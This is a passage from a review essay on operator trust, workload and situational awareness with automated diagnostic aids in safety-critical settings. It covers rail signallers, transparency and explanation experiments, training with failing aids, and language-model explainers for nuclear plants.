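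Wickens and colleagues added that Jamieson and Skraaning had not measured routine performance. They are right that an experiment that measures only how people handle failures can't show a trade-off with routine work. But this doesn't support the prediction that failures become harder to handle. If that prediction applied here, the experiment should have shown the effect whether or not routine work improved.

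Finally, they thought that the operators' own reports deserved more weight, since the operators had been asked directly about being out of the loop. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that the lumberjack effect does not predict how operators feel, and that the complaints could have come from unfamiliarity with the software or a dislike of automation. Either explanation is possible, but licensed operators also know from experience how quickly a fault can get worse, and they may have recognised a weakness that did not show up in these scenarios.

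In 2024 Endsley renewed the criticism, partly because the confidence intervals for awareness under different degrees of automation overlapped. Jamieson and Skraaning had the better argument on this point. Each operator worked with every degree of automation, so the statistical test removes stable differences between operators, while the published intervals include them. Overlapping intervals therefore don't show that the trend was due to chance.

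Wickens and colleagues concluded that it remains an open question whether the lumberjack effect applies to complex work. Jamieson and Skraaning went further, arguing that designers should not rely on it for such work because experiments in realistic settings have shown no consistent pattern. The evidence supports their caution more than it supports any claim that additional automation is harmless.

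### What counts as a failure of automation?

The dispute about the stuck valve widened. When the valve failed, the conditions for the next step of the procedure were not met, so the software could not continue. Wickens and colleagues would call this a plant failure, but for the crew the automation had also stopped helping.

In 2024 Skraaning and Jamieson proposed a classification of automation failures, and other researchers responded with 15 commentaries. The classification has three main categories, which the cooling-loop example can illustrate:

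- Elementary failures: the automation itself loses a function, for example because the diagnostic software crashes.
- Systemic failures: the automation does what its designers intended, but something it depends on lets it down. For example, a failed pressure sensor leads the software to report a leak.
- Breakdowns in interaction: the design does not suit the people who use it, for example because the software has switched to a mode that the operator can't see.

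Skraaning and Jamieson put mistakes by people and organisations, such as inadequate training, in a separate group. Some commentators thought this made it too easy to blame operators. Others pointed out that the categories overlap. A misleading diagnosis could come from a programming error or a bad sensor, and the operator may not be able to tell which.

The distinction still matters for research on automated diagnosis, because bad sensor data is an obvious reason good software can reach a wrong conclusion. Researchers have rarely studied such failures. Kanaan and Donmez reviewed experiments on automated driving for the 2024 exchange and found only two that involved systemic failures. In many experiments, the aid is wrong on a few trials that the researcher picked at random. None of the 15 commentaries argued that the usual experimental failures represent those in real workplaces.

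Experienced operators might handle systemic failures better than random ones. Someone who knows that a particular pressure sensor fails in cold weather can be suspicious of any diagnosis that depends on it. Random errors have no such pattern to learn, so experience is less likely to help. Students and professionals might therefore perform similarly in an experiment with random errors, even if they would perform very differently in a plant.

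Some researchers prefer to define failure from the operator's point of view, counting any loss of support or wrong output. By that definition, the nuclear experiment included an automation failure, because the software stopped. But a stopped procedure is much easier to notice than a wrong diagnosis, so the experiment can't show whether licensed crews would catch a wrong diagnosis. In the icing experiment, which is more relevant to that question, commercial pilots usually stalled when their display was wrong.

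### Signallers who use automation every day

Even professionals who take part in experiments have usually never used the automation before. *Understanding Is Key* (Balfe, Sharples and Wilson, 2018) instead studied 21 British rail signallers at work, all with at least five years' experience of Automatic Route Setting (ARS). ARS sets train routes according to the timetable and decides which late train should go first. Signallers monitor it and step in when they expect it to make a poor choice. Because ARS chooses and carries out actions, it goes well beyond diagnosis.

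An observer sat with the signallers for 24 sessions of 90 minutes and recorded every five seconds what they were doing. On average, they spent 48% of the time only monitoring, 9% intervening and 22% on things unrelated to signalling. These shares varied widely between people at the same workstation, even though the traffic was almost identical. Time spent intervening ranged from 1% to 19%.

After a session, each signaller rated 19 statements about ARS. Balfe and colleagues then compared signallers who intervened a lot with those who intervened little, relative to others at the same workstation. Those who intervened less were more likely to say that they understood how ARS worked and why it made its decisions, and they reported more trust in it. The groups differed on only one of the six statements about reliability and competence. Balfe and colleagues concluded that understanding may matter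 more than reliability or competence for trust in real, safety-critical automation.

That conclusion needs a qualification, because all the signallers used the same system and largely agreed about how well it performed. They all thought it worked well in normal conditions and strongly disagreed that it worked well during disruption. Reliability could therefore explain little of the difference between signallers, however much it mattered to all of them. This is compatible with laboratory findings that trust changes when researchers vary the automation's reliability. Once a system is reliable enough for daily use, differences in how people use it may depend on how they understand it.

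The comparison of high and low interveners also calls for some caution because it involved only 13 people. Balfe and colleagues compared individual statements about monitoring, intervention and quiet time, and found nine significant differences in 57 comparisons, when chance alone would produce about three. One signaller observed twice at the same workstation, on days without problems, intervened far more on one day than on the other, so a single session may be a poor guide to how much someone usually intervenes.

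It is also unclear whether understanding ARS better leads signallers to step in less, or the reverse. Signallers who understand it may step in less because they know when they don't need to. But those who step in less also see more of what ARS does, which may improve their understanding. Signallers rated their own understanding, so some high ratings may reflect confidence rather than knowledge.

The signallers' overall trust was only neutral, and most considered ARS less competent than themselves. Yet all but one chose to use it during the observations. Their trust seems to have been specific in Lee and See's sense, because they trusted ARS for ordinary traffic but not for disruption. This is sensible, but it means they expected less help from ARS during disruption, when they had the most work.

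Low trust was not associated with more monitoring. Signallers alternated between sitting up to watch the screens and leaning back to monitor them less closely, and they often intervened after a period of leaning back. Balfe and colleagues think alternating may be an effective way for experts to limit their workload while staying aware of the traffic, but they did not measure workload or awareness, so they can't confirm this. The signallers clearly valued keeping watch, since none of them left the workstation for more than three minutes.

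## Can interfaces and training improve all three at once?

The rail signallers who felt they understood their route-setting software also trusted it more and stepped in less. Designers of diagnostic aids want to build this understanding by showing operators how an aid reached its answer, and trainers want to build it by letting operators see the aid fail. Either method could improve one outcome and harm another. For example, an operator who reads the evidence behind a diagnosis may understand the fault better but also has more to do.

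To improve all three, an interface or training program has to lower workload (or at least not raise it), increase situational awareness, and bring trust closer to the aid's actual reliability. More trust therefore helps only operators who trusted the aid too little before.

### Transparency in 17 experiments

*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviewed 17 experiments from safety-critical fields, about half of them military, that compared less and more transparent displays. Nine of the experiments measured situational awareness, which improved with transparency in some, was unaffected in others and declined in none.

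Two experiments found that transparency increased workload. In one, people's eyes rested longer on a display with more symbols, which may mean harder mental work or just more to look at. In the other, NASA-TLX scores rose, mainly on the physical demand scale, and the experimenters attributed this to extra reading. The other experiments that reported workload found no change or a reduction.

Van de Merwe and colleagues conclude that transparency can improve awareness and performance without adding to workload when people respond to an aid's proposals or supervise automation. The evidence for these benefits is stronger than the evidence that workload doesn't rise, because the experiments had between 10 and 176 participants and the smaller ones could easily have missed a moderate increase. Twelve of the 17 experiments tested students or other people without expertise in the task.

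In six of the experiments, people judged proposals from the automation, which is the reviewed task most like judging a diagnosis. Participants mostly became better at telling good proposals from bad ones, and none of the six experiments found a change in workload. Only one measured awareness, and scores improved on one measure (SAGAT) but not on the other (SART). The review also did not cover trust, so it can't show whether transparency improves all three outcomes together.

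Skraaning and Jamieson ran three of the reviewed tests with licensed nuclear operators. In one, the automation told operators which equipment had failed and why, and their SART scores improved. In another, it left out the reason, and their scores didn't change. In the third, operators used separate displays to follow a program that ran the whole plant. Their awareness and workload did not differ from those of operators without these displays, but they detected fewer deviations in the plant and made fewer checks. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the operators struggled to watch the plant and the program at once, and that the extra displays drew their attention. If so, designers should put the evidence for a diagnosis on the displays that operators already use.

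In a more recent study, *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues asked 34 professional navigators to interpret information from an autonomous system that steers ships away from collisions and groundings. A dissertation on the same subject, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, reports that transparency affected situational awareness and task performance in collision avoidance but did not affect workload.

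### Does transparency expose wrong advice?

Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, tested 131 students on choosing between two uninhabited vehicles for a mission. Software called the Recommender advised them, and its advice was wrong on a quarter of the 200 missions. Students had up to 25 seconds for each decision.

The less transparent display showed how heavily the Recommender weighted each vehicle's travel time, fuel use and risk of discovery. The more transparent one added bar graphs of the Recommender's calculations, with symbols for the conditions it had taken into account, such as rain. About half the students also saw the Recommender labelled "highly" or "somewhat" confident.

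| Average result | Less transparent, no label | More transparent, no label | Less transparent, with label | More transparent, with label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted | 85% | 91% | 87% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 72% | 73% | 72% | 73% |
| Time for a correct decision | 11.9 s | 10.7 s | 11.4 s | 10.7 s |
| Workload rating (1–10) | 4.56 | 4.31 | 4.48 | 4.17 |
| Trust rating (1–5) | 2.29 | 2.58 | 2.52 | 2.62 |

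Transparency improved decisions, but almost entirely by making students accept more good advice. In 100 missions, the Recommender is right 75 times. Without labels, students using the less transparent display therefore chose the right vehicle about

0.85 × 75 + 0.72 × 25 = 82 times,

while those using the more transparent display did so about

0.91 × 75 + 0.73 × 25 = 87 times.

Of the extra five or so correct choices, 4.5 came from accepting correct advice. Students hardly improved at rejecting wrong advice.

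The Recommender's errors help to explain this. It either miscalculated the effect of a condition or left the condition out. If it left out rain, for example, the map showed rain on the vehicle's route but the graph had no rain symbol, so students had to compare the two to notice the omission. A transparent diagnostic aid could mislead operators in the same way. If the cooling-loop software didn't use the tank level, a list of the readings it used would look complete to anyone who didn't already know that the tank level mattered.

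Transparency can also make matters worse. In an experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues, cited by Tatasciore and colleagues, transparency left people more inclined to agree with the automation and less able to tell good advice from bad.

Students reported more trust with the more transparent display, although the Recommender was equally reliable with both. We can't tell from the ratings whether this brought their trust closer to the level its reliability warranted. The experimenters did not measure situational awareness.

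### Why didn't the confidence labels help?

The labels were accurate. The Recommender was right 45 times out of 50 when labelled "highly confident" and 30 times out of 50 when labelled "somewhat confident". Students paid attention to the labels, rejecting 74% of wrong advice marked "somewhat confident" but only 64% of wrong advice marked "highly confident". They also rejected more correct advice when it was marked "somewhat confident". The labels made students more sceptical of all the less confident advice but did not help them tell which of it was wrong, and students who saw labels did no better overall than those who did not.

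This seems to count against the idea that operators under time pressure should save their checks for the most doubtful diagnoses, but these students were not very short of time. They typically used less than half of their 25 seconds and had no other task, so they could check all the advice. Knowing what to check is most useful when there isn't time to check everything, which the experiment didn't test.

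Pilots have made a similar mistake with confidence information. In an experiment on icing by McGuirl and Sarter, which Tatasciore and colleagues describe, pilots who saw the aid's current confidence were less prone to automation bias than those who knew only its overall reliability. But many of them rejected all low-confidence advice, even when it was correct. Confidence information is much less useful if operators treat low confidence as a reason to do the opposite of what the aid says rather than to check the evidence.

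### Does the extra reading raise workload?

Students in the vehicle experiment decided about a second faster with the more transparent display and rated their workload slightly lower, even though it contained more information. The graphs set out calculations that the students would otherwise have done themselves. The students may also have saved time by checking less, since they became more inclined to agree with the Recommender.

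It is less clear that the aid reduced workload compared with having no aid. In 20 practice missions without it, the students who later worked without labels were right 84% of the time and gave an average workload rating of 4.16. With the less transparent display, they were no more accurate and rated their workload higher, though fatigue may have raised the later ratings because the practice missions came first in a two-hour session.

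Whether extra information slows operators down probably depends on what it replaces. Plotting the tank level beside the cooling-loop diagnosis would spare the operator a search, but a paragraph on how the software weighs its sensors would take several seconds to read, and the operator would still have to search. Even helpful graphs may not make up for a very short deadline, since transparency did not reduce the harm from the 12-second limit in Tatasciore and Loft's experiment. The evidence on displays for Army aviators is too contradictory to settle the question.

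### Explanations for spacecraft faults

Transparency in these experiments often meant showing calculations or the state of the automation. In *Effect of Explanations in AI-Assisted Anomaly Treatment for Human Spaceflight Missions*, Dutta, Josan and colleagues (2022) tested explanations of diagnoses by Daphne-AT, the assistant they developed for spacecraft faults. People used it in two sessions, one with explanations and one with only a diagnosis and a recommendation.

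In 2025, Dutta and colleagues made the same comparison with 30 people, split into three groups whose assistant had high, medium or low accuracy. With explanations, participants performed better, rated their trust and awareness higher, and were more confident in their answers. The researchers did not report lower workload. The assistant's accuracy affected performance, workload and confidence, but had no significant effect on trust or awareness.

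This is worrying for trust calibration, because participants trusted the assistant more when it explained itself but not detectably more when it was more accurate. However, everyone worked both with and without explanations, so the experiment could detect fairly small effects of explaining. Accuracy differed only between three small groups, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect of accuracy on trust. The awareness result also came from a survey, and a good explanation can make people feel better informed without helping them notice what the assistant has missed.

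A later experiment by Dutta, Josan and colleagues, *Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?* (2026), compared two kinds of explanation. In one session, the assistant gave participants basic explanations that described the likelihood of each diagnosis only in qualitative terms. In the other, it gave numerical likelihoods and detailed justifications. Each session included faults with a clear diagnosis and faults with an uncertain one. Participants did worse when the diagnosis was uncertain, and the detailed explanations were particularly effective at improving their performance on those faults.

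This makes sense because an operator gains little from a detailed argument for an obvious diagnosis. To limit reading under time pressure, a display could give a short explanation for clear faults and a fuller one when two causes are almost equally likely. We can't tell from the experiment whether the numbers or the justifications helped more, because the fuller explanations included both. The justifications may have helped more, since confidence labels alone didn't improve decisions in the vehicle experiment. Dutta and colleagues measured trust and reliance in 2026, but not workload or awareness, so we don't know how the fuller explanations affected either of those.

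In *Effects of Artificial Intelligence Decision Support Systems on Operator Trust and Workload*, Apak (2026) had experienced factory operators diagnose faults in a press line with two versions of an aid. One gave only warnings and error codes, and the other also gave causes, confidence cues and recommended repairs. Apak reports steadier trust, less effort and better awareness with the second version. But only three operators took part, the paper describes the results without giving scores, and Apak had not planned to measure awareness. Because the second version also recommended repairs, even a much larger study of this design couldn't separate the effect of the explanations from that of the recommendations.

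### Making operators assess the situation first

Operators can ignore an explanation, so another approach is to make them look at the situation before they see the aid's recommendation. *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh, 2023) reports two online experiments that tested this, each with 90 participants who decided whether a probe should attempt a landing on Mars.

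Some participants first looked at satellite positions, dust storms and the probe's entry angle, and judged whether conditions were safe. A control group skipped this step. Everyone then studied six charts of the planned trajectory and made a decision. They then saw the AI's recommendation and could change their decision.

The AI was always right in the first experiment. In the second, it was right 60% of the time, and participants had to discover for themselves which weather conditions it failed in. People who had assessed the conditions were significantly less likely to end up agreeing with a wrong recommendation (p = .0006). But they still agreed with roughly 40% of the wrong recommendations, and they reported more effort and mental demand than the control group.

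They had become more selective about which recommendations to follow, but their ratings of trust in the AI did not differ significantly from the control group's (p = .48).

The control group never saw the information about conditions, including the weather in which the AI failed. Simply having that information could explain much of the difference, so the experiment doesn't show that being made to assess the situation caused the benefit. A better test of this came later in the task, when half the participants had to mark each trajectory chart as good, bad or uncertain while the others only looked at the charts. Marking the charts did not significantly improve decisions, and it tended to make the task more demanding and frustrating.

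The evidence on awareness is indirect too. Srivastava and colleagues measured "shared situation awareness" by how often participants and the AI independently reached the same judgement. This measure shows whether people reached a particular conclusion, but not whether they knew the facts behind it, which a SAGAT question would test.

The experiment had no time limit, so it can't show whether operators would have time for the extra effort during an urgent fault. In the cooling loop, a compulsory look at the tank level would take a quarter of the available minute at every alarm, including the many with a correct diagnosis. Operators could also no longer choose to check only the doubtful diagnoses. Software could instead require the check only when its confidence in the diagnosis was low. This would take less time but miss errors made with high confidence.

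### Training with an aid that fails

Training has a practical advantage over the other remedies because operators do the extra work before the emergency. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested it in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* with 24 engineering students using AutoCAMS, the simulated life-support system. They told all the students that the aid could fail and warned them to check it. For half of the students, the aid worked perfectly on all ten training faults, while for the others it raised no alarm for two of the ten.

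The students then dealt with 14 more faults over 100 minutes. The aid missed the tenth and thirteenth and misdiagnosed the fourteenth. Of the students who had only received the warning, 80% failed to notice the first missed fault in time, compared with 18% of those who had experienced misses in training. At the second missed fault, the figures were 22% and 18%. The students who had only been warned apparently learned from the first miss what the others had learned in training, but in a real plant, failing to notice that first fault could have led to an accident.

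Training in which the aid missed faults did not help students catch its wrong diagnoses. About 74% of the students followed the aid's false diagnosis, and the numbers were almost equal in both groups. The training had taught students to watch for faults when the aid was silent, but not to check its diagnosis when it raised an alarm. During quiet periods, the trained students opened about a third more readings per minute.

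An earlier experiment found the reverse. Students who saw wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not monitor the system more closely when there was no alarm (Manzey, Bahner and Hueper, 2006, as reported by Bahner and colleagues). They seem to have judged the alarm and the diagnosis separately, which Lee and See call specificity. This is desirable because an aid can be good at detecting faults and poor at explaining them, but it means that training must include failures of both the alarm and the diagnosis.

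The gap may persist after training ends. In another process-control experiment, 45 people returned for testing a week after training. Those who had trained with an aid that missed faults showed very high automation bias when the aid gave a wrong diagnosis.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. These results qualify that conclusion. The warning alone did little, as the review would predict, but experiencing failures greatly reduced one kind of error, without eliminating it. Operators can also keep checking the automation after they regain trust in it, as they did after the early misdiagnosis in the later AutoCAMS experiment.

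Training can also miscalibrate operators' trust. In Bahner and colleagues' training sessions, the aid missed 20% of the faults. If an aid in a real plant misses only 1%, operators who take the training as typical will expect 20 times as many misses as occur and spend too much time looking for them. Trainers can reduce this risk by telling operators how reliable the real aid is and that the training contains extra failures. The experiment shows that operators can learn to catch a particular kind of failure, but it did not directly measure how the extra vigilance affects workload, awareness or trust.

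### New designs and language models

Some recent designs combine several of these ideas but have not yet produced results from operators. Cho and Lee (2026), in *Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants*, describe a display that an operator could use to choose the right procedure during an abnormal event. It presents:

- the most likely diagnosis, with other candidates and their confidence levels available at a click;
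- the plant systems that contributed most to the diagnosis, coloured red, orange or yellow on a diagram;
- the time left before the reactor shuts down automatically;
- a table showing whether the plant meets the conditions for starting the procedure;
- a warning if a sensor reading looks faulty.

Operators can select any item to see the relevant readings and how they have changed over time. In the cooling-loop example, such a display could warn that the pressure sensor looked faulty and show the tank level on the same screen. The countdown would help the operator decide whether there was time to check. These features address problems in the experiments, where checking was often slow and operators sometimes had no easy way to tell a bad diagnosis from a good one.

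Cho and Lee expect the display to reduce cognitive load and improve awareness, but they present only a design, which they plan to connect to a plant simulator and test with operators. That test should examine whether operators under the most time pressure ask for the alternative diagnoses, because they see only the top one until they do. It should also examine whether giving the diagnosis its own display draws attention away from the rest of the plant, as separate displays may have done in the third nuclear experiment by Skraaning and Jamieson.

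Other researchers are using large language models to explain diagnoses in plain language. Enlit World's *New AI tool could change how nuclear plant workers solve problems* describes a system from Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. A diagnostic program compares plant data with a physics-based model and calculates the probabilities of different faults. A second program puts the diagnostic program's reasoning into a structured form that limits what the language model can output. The language model then explains the fault to operators and can answer their questions.

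Argonne's engineers tried the system at a test facility for sodium-cooled reactor parts, where it correctly diagnosed a faulty sensor and explained the problem. They regard this as evidence that people can trust it in complex systems. The result suggests the software can work, but one correct diagnosis is weak evidence of reliability. The report also includes no measurements of operators' workload, awareness or trust.

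*Trustworthiness and Trust* (2025), by researchers at Old Dominion University and Idaho National Laboratory, reviews what might influence trust in language models at nuclear plants. With one proposed use, a chat interface, operators could ask about the plant's state instead of collecting the sensor data themselves. That would save work, but operators would also lose a regular reason to look at the readings, much as air traffic controllers may have when handovers were automated. The review is meant to guide later models and designs and does not test an aid on operators.

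Argonne's safeguard keeps the language model from adding facts that the diagnostic program didn't supply. It can't correct a wrong diagnosis, so the model could still give a fluent explanation, faithful to the program's output, of a leak that doesn't exist. The Daphne results suggest that operators might trust such an explanation, because explanations raised trust while the assistant's accuracy had no detectable effect on it. A fair test of such an aid would therefore include wrong diagnoses with explanations as clear as those for correct ones, and record whether operators under time pressure still opened the raw readings.
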